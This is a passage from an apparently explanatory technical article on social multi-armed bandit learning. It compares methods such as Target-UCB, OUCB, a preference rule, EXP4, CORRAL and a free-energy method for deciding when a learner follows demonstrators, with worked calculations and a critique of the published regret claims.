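
1/N = 1/M + gap² / (C ln t)

With C = 2, this gives about 21 pulls of the opponent's arm by trial 2,000, at a cost of 18 units.

The sub-optimal demonstrator causes the same problem, and its influence is harder to overcome. By the same formula, the learner pulls the second-best arm about 320 times in 2,000 trials, which loses 64 units of reward even if it has already found the best arm. The learner is also more likely to abandon the best arm permanently. If the best arm succeeds once and then fails, its average is 1/2. If it succeeds twice and then fails, its average is 2/3. Both are below the 0.7 average of the demonstrator's favourite, which also has a bonus,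 so the learner is unlikely to return to the best arm. The chance that the best arm fails at least once in its first three pulls is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

If the demonstrator pulls the best arm even very rarely, the learner does recover, but very slowly. For example, two arms might have averages of 0.9 and 0.8, with a demonstrator that chooses the better one once in a thousand trials. If the learner's first pull of the better arm fails, it has to wait about 2,000 trials until the demonstrator has pulled that arm twice. Then the bonus returns, the learner tries the arm once more, and the bonus disappears again for about another thousand trials. If all of these later tries succeed, the learner's average for the arm passes 0.8 on the fifth, after roughly 6,000 trials and 600 units of lost reward.

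Lupu and colleagues tested these two arms in 2018, averaging over 2,000 runs. They compared Target-UCB with a follower that always takes the demonstrator's most frequent arm, using demonstrators that chose the better arm with probability 0.001, 0.5 or 0.9. Target-UCB converged much faster with better demonstrators. It still converged with the worst one, while the follower did not. The plots cover about 15,000 trials, too few to meet the theorem's requirement even with the best demonstrator, so Target-UCB can converge before its guarantee applies. But all three demonstrators sometimes chose the better arm, so the experiment didn't test the case in which the method breaks down, where the demonstrator never chooses it.

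A bad target can make Target-UCB perform worse than plain UCB. The researchers acknowledged that they had not addressed how a learner could detect that following the target is a mistake, which is the main gap in their work.

### Trusting the average of a crowd

If there are many demonstrators, the learner can pool their choices. Lupu and colleagues did this with networks of 20 agents, each running Target-UCB with its neighbours' average choices as the target. On random ten-armed bandits, regret was much lower in all five network layouts than for a single UCB learner. However, all the agents in these networks had the same goal and were learning.

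Zong, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed another UCB-based method, OUCB, in *Social Bandit Learning*. According to Mirzaei and colleagues, OUCB and Target-UCB are both optimistic about the average of the observed policies, assuming that this average picks the best arm more often than chance. Karimian, Mirzaei and colleagues point out in *Who to Learn from* that OUCB's performance depends heavily on tuning its two extra settings, β₁ and β₂.

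A large random crowd does surprisingly little harm to such a method. Karimian and colleagues explain that random agents choose all arms equally often, so a slight lean towards the best arm is enough to make it stand out. (With 100 random agents and one learner to watch, OUCB beat their own method on ten arms but lost to it on 100.)

Suppose a group contains one optimal demonstrator and 100 random ones on the reference task. The group picks the best arm 10.9% of the time and each other arm 9.9% of the time. After t trials, the best arm has an expected lead of t pulls over any other arm, and the standard deviation of that lead is about √(20t). The expected lead is twice the standard deviation after 80 trials and three times after 180. The random agents delay the learner, but their choices average out over time because each agent makes a new random choice on every trial.

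Opponents all pull the worst arm every time, so their choices concentrate on it. Mirzaei and colleagues tested a group with one useful agent, three opponents and two random agents, and both OUCB and Target-UCB did notably badly. If the useful agent is an optimal demonstrator, the group picks the best arm 20% of the time, the worst arm 53% of the time and each of the others about 3% of the time. These methods assume that others choose the best arm more often than chance, which is true here, since they choose it twice as often. But that assumption isn't strong enough, because the group chooses the worst arm even more often. Adding random agents would move these percentages towards 10% but never reverse their order.

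Random agents do help Target-UCB in one way. They pull every arm from time to time, so the best arm can regain its bonus and the learner can't lose it permanently. The poor result in the mixed group therefore reflects slow learning more than permanent failure. Some of the slowness may come from the settings. Mirzaei and colleagues used C = 2 for Target-UCB, as its inventors did, but C = 1/2 for plain UCB, so Target-UCB may have explored more than it needed to.

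A crowd can mislead the learner even if it contains no opponents. Suppose the learner watches one optimal demonstrator and three experts at unrelated tasks, whose favourite arms are in effect random. About half the time, the three experts favour different wrong arms, so the best arm ties with three others. In another 22.5% of cases, none of the three favours the best arm and at least two share a favourite, so a wrong arm is the most popular. These experts never change their choices, so their errors, unlike those of a random crowd, don't cancel out however long the learner watches.

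## Can the learner rate demonstrators by the rewards it earns when it follows them?

Pooling everyone's choices fails when the unhelpful agents stick to the same wrong arms. A learner can avoid this by judging each demonstrator separately, using the rewards it earns when it follows that demonstrator. Choosing whom to follow then becomes a second bandit problem, in which the learner can follow one of the demonstrators or choose for itself.

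### The preference method

Karimian and colleagues built a method on this idea. The learner keeps a number H, called a preference, for each candidate, including itself. All preferences start at zero. On each trial it picks candidate i with probability

π(i) = exp(H(i)) / sum over all candidates j of exp(H(j))

This formula is known as a softmax. If the learner picks itself, its solo method chooses the arm. If it picks a demonstrator, it pulls the arm that the demonstrator has pulled most often so far. It then compares the reward R with R̄, the average of its rewards to date, and changes every preference:

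- if the candidate's latest action was the arm pulled, H rises by α(R − R̄)(1 − π)
- otherwise, H falls by α(R − R̄)π

The constant α sets the step size. An above-average reward from an arm raises the learner's preference for everyone who chose that arm and lowers its preference for everyone else, and a below-average reward does the reverse. The learner can therefore rate a demonstrator without following it, whenever the two choose the same arm.

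Suppose the learner watches one optimal demonstrator, one random demonstrator and one opponent on the reference task. It picks each of the four candidates with probability 25%, its average reward is 0.4 and α is 0.5. The table shows one update for each demonstrator, assuming no other candidate chose the same arm.

| Learner follows | Result | Change in that demonstrator's H | Change in each other H | New chance of following it |
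|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Worst arm, no reward | −0.15 | +0.05 | 21.4% |
| Optimal | Best arm, reward | +0.225 | −0.075 | 31.0% |
| Random, latest action matches | No reward | −0.15 | +0.05 | 21.4% |
| Random, latest action differs | No reward | +0.05 | +0.05 | 25% |

The last row is the usual one for a random demonstrator. The learner pulls its most frequent arm, but nine times out of ten the demonstrator's latest action was a different arm, so the failure doesn't count against it. (This follows the pseudocode. In their text, Karimian and colleagues say that the chosen demonstrator always shares in the update.)

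They derive the rule by gradient ascent on expected reward, but the derivation covers only the candidate that the learner picked. They add the same credit for every candidate that agreed with it, so that the learner can learn more from each reward. This makes groups easy to rate, because if three opponents all pull the worst arm, one failure on that arm counts against all three.

Random demonstrators don't form such groups, and Karimian and colleagues call them the worst agents for the learner to have around. They argue that the update depends on whether actions match, and a uniform policy makes this as uncertain as possible. A random demonstrator is also equally likely to match the learner whichever arm the learner picks, so the rewards from those matches have about the same average as all the learner's rewards. The rule subtracts that average, so the gains and losses in the demonstrator's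 score roughly cancel. An opponent's score falls steadily because its matches all come from an arm that earns 0.05.

A random demonstrator is "worst" only in the sense of being hardest to rate, since the learner loses more reward by following an opponent. Part of the difficulty comes from the preference method, which doesn't use the demonstrator's consistency as evidence, although three or four actions are enough to tell a random demonstrator from a consistent one.

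### When the ratings helped

Karimian and colleagues tested the method with one expert hidden among 10 or 100 random agents and compared the results with those of the same learner working alone. The rewards were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the arms' average rewards lay between −10 and 10. Each run lasted 1,000 trials, and they averaged the results over 300 runs.

| | 10 random agents | 100 random agents |
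|---|---|---|
| 10 arms | No significant difference in reward | No gain |
| 100 arms | Considerable gain | Smaller gain |

With ten arms, the learner had little to gain from finding the expert. The two highest of ten mean rewards drawn from that range differ by about 1.8 on average, so a few pulls of each arm are usually enough to identify the best one. Finding the expert among 100 random agents takes longer, because the learner initially picks the expert on only one trial in 102. With 100 arms, trying each arm once uses up a tenth of the run, and a good demonstrator saves the learner much of that search.

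The solo method, decaying epsilon-greedy, was also fairly weak. It pulls the arm with the best average so far, except for random pulls that become rarer over time. On the paper's schedule, a solo learner makes about 46 random pulls in 1,000 trials with ten arms, and about 240 with 100 arms. The gain on 100 arms might have been smaller compared with a better solo method such as Thompson sampling.

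OUCB, which pools everyone's choices, had lower regret than the preference method on ten arms when there were 100 random agents. With no random agents and a single Thompson sampler to watch, the preference method had lower regret. Karimian and colleagues also tried a wider range of settings for OUCB, with one learner and 100 random agents. Their method chose the best arm on the last trial in a larger share of runs than OUCB at every setting except one, where the two tied. That measure doesn't include losses on earlier trials, so it doesn't change OUCB's advantage on regret.

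In another test, the demonstrators' quality changed during the run. Alongside 100 random agents were four whose chance of taking the best arm followed a schedule:

- One rose from 0% to 80% by trial 80.
- One rose from 0% to 100% by trial 200.
- One rose slowly from 10% and reached 100% at trial 900.
- One started at 90% and lost a point per trial, so that it was choosing at random by trial 90.

The learner first favoured the demonstrator that improved fastest, then switched at around trial 200 to the one that had just reached 100%. That demonstrator had overtaken the first at trial 160, so the ratings lagged by about 40 trials. After trial 90, the learner favoured the failing demonstrator about as much as the random ones.

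The scores evidently track demonstrators' quality, but these switches probably made little difference to reward. The learner pulls the arm that a demonstrator has pulled most often, which is the best arm for both the 80% and the 100% demonstrator. Even the failing demonstrator remained safe to follow, because by trial 90 it had pulled the best arm about 45 times and each other arm about five times, and its later random pulls would almost never change which arm it had pulled most.

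### A guarantee for the worst case

Karimian and colleagues give no bound on regret. EXP4, a method from 2002, has one that holds even if an adversary chooses the rewards. It treats every source of advice as an "expert", however bad the advice is. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* describes the steps on each trial:

1. Each expert gives a probability for every arm. A consistent non-learner puts all its probability on one arm.
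2. The learner averages these probabilities, using its current weight for each expert, and draws an arm.
3. It takes the loss, which is 1 minus the reward, and divides it by the probability with which it pulled that arm. The estimated loss of every other arm is zero.
4. It charges each expert the estimated loss times the probability that the expert gave to the arm. An expert's weight is proportional to exp(−η × its total charges), where η is a small constant.

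Like the preference method, EXP4 uses the reward from an arm to rate every demonstrator who recommended it. The division in step 3 corrects for how often the learner pulls each arm, so the estimates are right on average.

Suppose the five experts on the reference task are one demonstrator of each basic type and the learner itself, which starts by guessing. On the first trial, the learner pulls the worst arm with probability 0.24. If it does and gets no reward, the opponent's charge is 1/0.24, or about 4.2, and the random demonstrator and the learner are each charged a tenth of that. With the theorem's recommended η for 2,000 trials, about 0.0127, the opponent's weight falls only from 20% to 19.2%. At the average rate, the opponent's weight takes about 210 trials to fall to a tenth of the optimal demonstrator's.

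The guarantee is that the expected regret against the best single expert is at most

√(2TK ln N)

for T trials, K arms and N experts. (The survey's theorem prints K and N the wrong way round, but its proof gives this formula.) With T = 2,000, K = 10 and N = 5, the bound is about 254. This is the loss relative to the best expert, not the best arm. If the best expert available were the sub-optimal demonstrator, which loses 400, the guarantee would allow a total loss of 654.

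The reference task is easy by the standards of this theory because the average rewards never change. A solo learner loses roughly 47, less than a fifth of the worst-case guarantee. The gap widens with time because the guarantee grows with √T, while the solo learner's loss grows with ln T. At 200,000 trials, the guarantee is about 2,540 and the loss is about 76.

EXP4 may well do better than its bound. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a bound with the same dependence on T, K and N but a larger constant, which would give about 620 here, so the exact number depends heavily on the method of proof. A different algorithm can also lower the regret when there are few experts. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) notes that an earlier result implies a bound of order √(NT) when there are no more experts than arms, which is 100 here before multiplying by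 an unstated constant. The same paper proves a lower bound of order √(KT ln(N/K)) when experts outnumber arms, so with many experts, any algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T.

Some "best of both worlds" methods aim to keep the worst-case protection while losing less reward on easy tasks. *Adaptive Learning Rate for Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (2024) proves bounds of this kind for bandits with expert advice. If a learner is confident that its rewards come from fixed averages, plain EXP4 gives up a lot of reward for protection the learner probably doesn't need.

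### Keeping the solo learner in practice

EXP4 assumes that an expert's advice is equally good whether or not the learner takes it. This holds for demonstrators that do not learn, but it can fail for the learner's own solo method, which is also a candidate and improves only with data.

*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) studies a "master" algorithm that chooses among several learning algorithms. An algorithm that starts by exploring a lot looks bad, so the master picks it less often. It then gets less feedback and never reaches the stage where it would have done well. The paper calls this starvation. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2017) describes the same problem with experts that learn only when selected.

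On the reference task, the preference method could leave the learner following a sub-optimal demonstrator almost all the time. Suppose the learner watches only that demonstrator and updates its solo method only when it uses its own guess. Its guesses earn 0.39 on average, while the demonstrator's arm earns 0.7. If α is 0.5 and each update is of average size, the learner will use its own guess about 13 times in the first 100 trials, little more than once per arm. By then it will do so only 4% of the time. If its guesses don't improve, it will use them only about 24 times in 2,000 trials and lose close to 400 in reward, compared with roughly 47 for a solo learner.

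Ordinary regret bounds can hide this failure because, as Singla and colleagues point out, these bounds compare the learner with the advice that each expert actually gave during the run. An expert starved of feedback gave bad advice, so a learner can match it and still do badly. The useful comparison is with how the expert would have done if it had made every choice and received all the feedback.

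Agarwal and colleagues proved that no master can always meet this standard. They constructed a task and two algorithms, one of which has constant regret on its own, such that the regret of any master combining them grows linearly with T. Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for experts that run standard learning algorithms. These are worst cases, and both groups avoided them under extra assumptions. Singla and colleagues let the master block some of the feedback that the experts receive, so that it can guide how they learn.

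CORRAL, the solution from Agarwal and colleagues, makes the master reduce an algorithm's probability more slowly as its losses add up. EXP4's weights fall exponentially with total loss, whereas CORRAL's probabilities fall roughly in proportion to 1/(total loss). If one of two algorithms has a total loss that is higher by ten, after multiplying by the learning rate, an exponential rule picks it about once in 22,000 trials, while CORRAL's basic rule still picks it 9% of the time. CORRAL also raises the learning rate of an algorithm that it rarely picks, so that it can respond quickly if that algorithm improves.

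Researchers are still working on the problem of starvation. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies how to choose which language model should answer each prompt. Models that the system chooses more often get more feedback, so the paper's algorithm directs a limited feedback budget to the models it would learn most about.

A social learner can solve this problem more easily because it knows which arm it pulled. It can update its beliefs about that arm from every reward, no matter who suggested the arm. Mirzaei and colleagues' algorithm does this. Karimian and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't specify whether the solo method learns from trials on which the learner followed someone else, although this could matter a great deal.

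After a Thompson sampler has followed the sub-optimal demonstrator for 100 trials, updating its beliefs each time, it has an estimate of about 0.7 for that demonstrator's arm and no data on the other nine. When it next chooses an arm itself, the average it draws for each untried arm has a 0.3 probability of exceeding 0.7, so at least one of the nine does so about 96% of the time. The learner therefore nearly always uses its own turn to try a new arm instead of repeating the demonstrator's.

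The learner still needs those turns even with shared updates. The survey that describes EXP4 also proves a bound for EXP3, a related solo method, when something else chooses the arms it observes. If every arm has at least probability ε of being pulled on each trial, the regret of EXP3's own recommendations is at most √(2T ln K / ε). On the reference task over 2,000 trials, this is about 300 if ε is 0.1 and 960 if ε is 0.01. If some arms have no chance of being pulled, the bound doesn't apply. A learner that updates from every reward can therefore rely on its fallback only if it still explores some arms that nobody recommends.

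### Demonstrators that earn trust and then mislead

A demonstrator that does not learn can still give good advice for a long time and then turn bad, for example if it follows a fixed schedule of taking the best arm for 1,000 trials and the worst arm after that. The closest test by Karimian and colleagues used the demonstrator that declined from 90%, but it declined only to random choice, so the figures below are calculations for the reference task.

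If the learner scores a demonstrator by the plain average of the rewards from following it, a long good record makes the learner slower to detect that the demonstrator has gotten worse. Suppose the learner's own choices have averaged 0.7, and it follows the demonstrator as long as the demonstrator's average is higher. After 100 good trials, it takes about 31 bad ones to bring the average below 0.7, and the learner loses 26 units of reward in the process. After 1,000 good trials, it takes about 308 bad ones, and the learner loses 262 units.

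A score that gives more weight to recent rewards reacts much faster. If each new reward gets a weight of 5%, the expected score falls below 0.7 after six bad trials, however long the good record was. But five unrewarded pulls in a row would also make the learner drop an optimal demonstrator.

The preference rule reacts slowly for another reason. When the learner follows a demonstrator and gets a poor reward, the demonstrator's preference falls in proportion to 1 − π, which is tiny if the learner already follows it almost always. Take a learner that copies the demonstrator's latest action and otherwise relies on itself, having found the best arm. With α = 0.5 and average-sized updates, the loss before its trust falls to 50% depends heavily on where that trust started:

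| Chance of following when the advice turns bad | Loss before it falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 10 |
| 99% | about 100 |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 |

The method of Karimian and colleagues copies the demonstrator's most frequent action instead, which gives some protection. If the demonstrator switched from the best arm to the worst after 1,000 trials, the learner would keep pulling the best arm for another 1,000. But the rule works badly for an opponent that reforms, because the learner would keep pulling the opponent's old arm and getting poor rewards. Since the opponent's latest action is now a different arm, the pseudocode would raise the opponent's preference after each failure.

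EXP4's guarantee compares the learner only with experts that it could have followed for the whole run, although it holds even if a demonstrator times its change by watching the learner. Suppose one demonstrator takes the best arm for 1,000 trials and then the worst for 1,000, a second does the reverse, and the other three experts are random. Following either of the first two throughout loses 850, so the guarantee allows a loss of 1,104. A learner that switched from the first to the second after trial 1,000 would lose nothing, but EXP4 would probably switch much too late. Halfway through, the second demonstrator's weight would be about 1/48,000 of the first one's, and it would need nearly all the remaining trials to catch up.

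Including a well-practised solo learner among the five experts makes the guarantee much stronger. If the solo learner's recommendations lose 47 over the run, roughly what they would lose if it learned alone, the total loss is at most about 301 however the demonstrators behave.

The learner can do even better on this task by trusting its beliefs about arms more than its record of who was right. After 1,000 trials with an optimal demonstrator, it has pulled the best arm about 1,000 times and knows that the arm's average reward is close to 0.9. If the demonstrator then switches to the worst arm, a learner that checks advice against these beliefs needs only a few pulls to reject that arm. The beliefs must come from the learner's own rewards, which the demonstrator can't change afterward, because outcomes that an expert reports might be false.

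This defence relies on the arms' average rewards staying the same. If they can change, a trusted demonstrator that moves to another arm may have turned bad or may have found a better arm. Its actions look the same in both cases, so the learner has to pull the new arm to find out, and may need to keep checking the old one too.

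## How does the free-energy method choose between following and exploring alone?

On every trial, the free-energy method of Mirzaei and colleagues compares what each demonstrator does with what the learner currently believes about the arms. If a demonstrator's behavior fits those beliefs well enough, the learner follows that demonstrator. Otherwise it acts on its own beliefs. The method keeps no record of which demonstrators have given good advice.

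### One trial, step by step

Each trial has four steps:

1. The learner draws an arm from its current policy, then sees its own reward and every demonstrator's action.
2. It updates its estimate of each demonstrator's policy.
3. It updates its belief about the arm it pulled and recalculates its Thompson policy p, which gives the probability that each arm is the best.
4. It forms one candidate policy for each agent, including itself, and adopts the one with the lowest free energy for the next trial.

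The estimate in step 2 is a moving average. For each demonstrator, the learner keeps one number for each of the ten arms, starting at 1. After every action, it multiplies all ten numbers by 0.9 and adds 0.1 to the number for the arm the demonstrator took. It then divides each number by their total to get probabilities, and mixes these with the uniform policy, which has a weight of 0.15, so no estimated probability can fall below 0.015.

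This average changes slowly at first because each of the first few actions adds 0.1 to a total of about 10. The table shows the smoothed estimate for a demonstrator that always chooses the same arm.

| Actions seen | Estimated probability of the demonstrator's arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.86 |

A learner using Bayes' rule can distinguish a consistent demonstrator from a random one after three or four actions, but this estimate takes 24 to pass 0.5. The delay keeps the learner from following an opponent too soon, but it also means the learner misses an expert's help in some of the early trials, when that help is most useful. Once the total has settled at 1, the average adapts much faster. If the demonstrator then switches to another arm, half the weight moves to that arm within seven trials.

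Step 3 also approximates p, because calculating it exactly requires a slow integral. The learner draws from its beliefs many times and counts how often each arm has the highest draw. An arm that never has the highest draw would get a probability of zero, and the method uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore add a small constant to every probability, which affects what their convergence theorem guarantees.

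### What free energy means

The term "free energy" comes from thermodynamics. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) gives the example of a box of molecules. If all the molecules move to the left, their energy can drive a turbine, but if they move at random, only part of the same energy can do work. That part is the free energy, which equals the total energy minus the temperature times the entropy, a measure of disorder.

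Outside physics, people use the name "free energy" for almost any quantity that combines an average loss with an entropy. Gottwald and Braun distinguish two main uses. The first describes a trade-off between doing well and either staying uncertain or staying close to a reference policy. The second measures how far beliefs and actions deviate from a reference model, and is the basis of "active inference", a theory of how brains work. The social learner uses the first kind, so its success or failure is not evidence for or against the brain theory.

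Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, worked out the trade-off for agents that can't afford to think for long. An antelope that considered every escape route would be eaten before it had picked one. In their model, an agent starts with a prior policy p₀ and moves to a new policy π if the gain in utility U justifies the cost of changing. It maximises

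average of U under π − (1/β) × KL(π, p₀)

where KL(π, p₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over actions of π(a) ln(π(a)/p₀(a)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The best policy multiplies each prior probability by exp(βU(a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. When β is very large, the agent simply takes the best action, and when β is zero it keeps its prior. Free energy is this same quantity with a minus sign, so the agent wants it to be as low as possible.

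*Reinforcement Learning with Subspaces using Free Energy Paradigm* (Ghorbani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2020) used the idea to choose between simplified views of a single task. An agent in a maze may learn faster if it tracks only one of its two coordinates, but it then confuses places that need different moves. The agent in the paper calculated a free energy for each simplified view and for the full one, and used the view with the lowest. In a maze where only one coordinate mattered, it kept using that coordinate, while older methods switched to the full view early.

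Mirzaei and colleagues, from the same research group, replaced the simplified views with other agents. This is a big change because all the views in the maze came from the agent's own rewards, whereas a demonstrator may have entirely different goals.

### From free energy to a single score

Let q be the learner's estimate of one agent's policy. For any policy π that the learner might adopt, the free energy for that agent is

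F = c × KL(π, p) + H(π) + KL(π, q)

The first term is large when π differs from the learner's own evidence. The entropy of π, H(π), is large when π is close to random. The last term is large when π differs from what the agent does. The constant c weights the learner's own evidence, and Mirzaei and colleagues set it to 0.5.

The entropy cancels against part of the last term, which leaves

F = sum over arms of π(a) × [c ln(π(a)/p(a)) − ln q(a)]

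This is Ortega and Braun's trade-off with p as the prior, 1/c as β and ln q(a) as the utility. The method therefore treats an arm as better the more often the observed agent chooses it. Mirzaei and colleagues justify this by assuming that the other agents are rational. That assumption gives the wrong answer when the other agent is an opponent, and then only the prior p protects the learner from following it.

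To find the best π, move q inside the logarithm:

F = c × sum over arms of π(a) ln( π(a) / (p(a) × q(a)^(1/c)) )

The products p(a) × q(a)^(1/c) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide each product by Z to get a proper policy, π*. The formula then becomes

F = c × KL(π, π*) − c ln Z

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The candidate policy for this agent is therefore π*, and its free energy is −c ln Z. Since c is the same for everyone, the agent with the highest Z has the lowest free energy.

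With c = 0.5, the exponent 1/c is 2, so Z is the probability that one arm drawn from the learner's Thompson policy and two drawn from the agent's estimated policy are all the same. The agent's two draws match more often when the agent chooses consistently, and the learner's evidence determines how often the learner's draw matches them.

The learner scores itself with q = p, so its own Z is the probability that three draws from p all give the same arm. If that is the highest score, the learner draws its next arm from p.

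### Scores on the reference task

Once the estimates have settled, a consistent demonstrator has a q of 0.865 on its favourite arm and 0.015 on each of the others. A random demonstrator has a q of about 0.1 on every arm. The table gives Z, with c = 0.5, for three states of the learner's knowledge. In the first, p is uniform. In the second, p is 0.55 on the best arm, 0.35 on the second-best and 0.0125 on each other arm. In the third, p is 0.9 on the best arm, 0.08 on the second-best and 0.0025 on each other arm.

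| Agent | No evidence | Some evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.075 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Sub-optimal | 0.075 | 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Learner itself | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Opponent | 0.075 | 0.0096 | 0.0021 |

With no evidence, the opponent looks as attractive as the optimal demonstrator, because the two behave identically.

The random demonstrator would score 0.010 whatever the learner believes if the moving average of its actions were perfectly flat. At this rate, the moving average is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 actions, which raises the average score to about 0.013 under a uniform p. A learner that knew nothing would therefore slightly prefer following the random demonstrator to exploring alone. This preference does no harm, because the learner would be guessing anyway, and two rewards from one untried arm are enough to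 raise its own score to 0.021.

The middle column shows why following is useful. On its own, the learner would pull the best arm only 55% of the time and lose about 0.13 per trial. The candidate policy from the optimal demonstrator puts more than 99.9% probability on the best arm. The learner's own evidence is still weak, but it commits to that arm because a consistent agent's choices agree with the evidence. The sub-optimal demonstrator also scores better than the learner, so a learner that could watch only this demonstrator would follow it to the wrong arm.

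The opponent has now dropped below the random demonstrator. This matters because the candidate policies alone offer little protection. If the learner followed the opponent at this stage, it would still pull the worst arm 98% of the time, even though it gives that arm only a 1.25% chance of being the best. The learner avoids this by choosing a different agent.

In the last column, the learner chooses its own policy over the demonstrators'. Its own score is roughly p³, where p is now the probability on the best arm, and the optimal demonstrator's is roughly p × 0.865². The learner therefore stops following when p passes about 0.865, a threshold that comes from the 15% smoothing. Without smoothing, a perfectly consistent demonstrator that agreed with the learner would always score higher, and the learner would keep following it. When the learner stops following, its own policy loses only about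 0.03 per trial, and it also gives the learner more evidence about the other arms.

### How following an opponent exposes it

Only rewards can change p, and each reward updates the learner's belief about only the arm it pulled. A learner that follows an opponent therefore collects evidence only about the arm the opponent recommends.

A learner may have a settled estimate of an opponent's policy before it has pulled any arm. It then follows the opponent, and each pull of the worst arm fails 95% of the time. After m failures and no successes on that arm, the probability that it is the best of the ten is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose nine items from m + 10.

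| Failures on the opponent's arm | p for that arm | Opponent's Z | Learner's own Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0036 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 | 0.012 |

After one failure the opponent is still slightly ahead, but after two the learner stops following it. The two pulls lose 1.7 units of reward. Two failures are still enough even if there is one lucky success along the way.

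A real learner would usually be even quicker, because its estimate of the opponent starts out weak. After five actions, the opponent's arm has an estimated probability of only 0.15. If the learner has pulled that arm once and failed, the opponent's score is 0.009, already below the learner's own.

Following an optimal demonstrator has the opposite effect. A typical run of 20 pulls of the best arm, with 18 successes, raises p for that arm from 0.1 to 0.33, even if the learner has tried no other arm. The demonstrator's score rises from 0.075 to 0.25, while the learner's own score is 0.04, so the learner keeps following.

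The evidence is about arms, so two failures on the worst arm count against every opponent in a group, as they would under the preference method.

For the same reason, the method copes well with a demonstrator that turns bad. Suppose p is 0.55 on the best arm and 0.35 on the second-best, as in the middle column above, and the optimal demonstrator suddenly switches to the worst arm. For a few trials, the learner's estimate of the demonstrator still favours the old arm. Multiplying that estimate by p keeps the learner on the old arm too, with less than 1% on the worst arm. After the fourth bad action, the learner's own score is higher and it stops following. It loses almost nothing, whereas a learner that rated demonstrators by their average reward could lose hundreds of units if the demonstrator had a long good record.

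### What the constant c controls

The value of c determines how much the method rewards consistency. For a learner with a uniform p, the table shows the free energy of consistent and random demonstrators, and how many failures it then takes before the learner drops an opponent and acts alone.

| c | Consistent demonstrator | Random demonstrator | Failures needed to drop an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
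| 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.30 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | No initial preference for it |
| 2 | 3.19 | 2.30 | No initial preference for it |

At c = 1, every agent ties when p is uniform, because Z is then the average of q over the arms, which is always 0.1. When c is above 1, the method ranks a random demonstrator above a consistent one, which defeats its purpose. As c approaches zero, the learner's evidence stops affecting the choice, and the learner imitates whoever is most consistent, even an opponent.

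Mirzaei and colleagues chose 0.5 by grid search, trying many combinations of settings and keeping the best. They suggest a lower value if the learner has been told that a competent agent is present. The learner would then commit to an expert sooner, but it would also stay with an opponent longer if the information were wrong.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Mirzaei and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that if c is between 0 and 1, and the learner adds a small constant to its Thompson policy and to its estimates of the others' policies, it eventually follows either its own policy or that of an expert whose policy is equivalent to the optimal one. They conclude that the learner converges to the optimal policy whoever it watches.

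The first part of the proof shows that exploration never stops. The added constant keeps every probability in p and q at or above some ε > 0, so each arm's probability in a candidate policy is at least ε × ε^(1/c), which is ε³ when c = 0.5. Over unlimited time, the learner therefore pulls every arm infinitely often and learns all the average rewards, so p concentrates on the best arm as much as the constant allows.

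In the second part, the agent with the highest Z at that point is one whose policy puts as much probability as possible on the best arm. The learner's own policy does this, so no agent can score higher, and only an agent that reliably takes the best arm can tie. With the 15% smoothing used in the experiments, even an optimal demonstrator can't tie, because its score approaches 0.75 while the learner's approaches 1. In the limit, the learner therefore always ends up acting alone.

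The proof needs c to be below 1 to show that Z is highest at a concentrated policy. It uses the fact that Z rises with each probability in q to conclude that the maximum must lie at a corner, where one arm has as much probability as it can get. That fact alone isn't enough, because the probabilities add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. The conclusion does follow if 1/c is greater than 1, because q^(1/c) then curves upward and some concentrated policy always scores at least as well as a spread-out one. If c were above 1, the conclusion would still hold in the limit, where p is already almost entirely on one arm, but the early preference for consistent demonstrators would not.

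"Convergence" here describes what the learner does after unlimited experience, not how quickly it gets there. If ε is 0.001, the proof guarantees only that a learner following somebody has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of trying a given arm on each trial. The real chance is usually far higher, but the proof doesn't establish that.

A learner's policy can also converge to the optimal one while its regret keeps growing much faster than a logarithm. For example, if the learner's chance of pulling an arm with a gap of 0.2 falls as 1/√t, its regret is about 18 after 2,000 trials and 179 after 200,000.

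Mirzaei and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that the method "maintains logarithmic regret", a claim they had already made in the abstract of a March 2024 preprint, but they don't prove any bound on regret. Thompson sampling on its own does have such bounds, including the result of Kaufmann and colleagues and a worst-case bound of order √(KT ln T) for K arms and T trials, which is listed in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). Neither bound automatically applies to the method, because a social learner that is following somebody doesn't choose arms as Thompson sampling would.

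If the learner draws its actions from the adjusted policy, as the proof assumes, the added constant ε also makes it pull each inferior arm with probability ε forever. The nine gaps on the reference task add up to 5.1, so the learner loses 5.1 × ε per trial. With a constant of 0.001, the loss is about 10 units over 2,000 trials and 505 over 100,000, where the Lai-Robbins figure for a solo learner is 71. This regret grows in proportion to time, so Theorem 1 and logarithmic regret can't both hold for a learner with a fixed constant. The earlier proof by Ghorbani and colleagues has the same limitation because it relies on a policy that explores at random with a fixed probability.

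Auer and colleagues noted in 2002 that a constant rate of random exploration makes regret grow linearly. They proved that regret grows at most logarithmically if the exploration rate falls in proportion to 1/t and the learner knows a lower limit on the gap between the best arm and the second-best. If 1/t replaced the social learner's constant, the loss from that term on the reference task would be about 27 units after 2,000 trials and 47 after 100,000.

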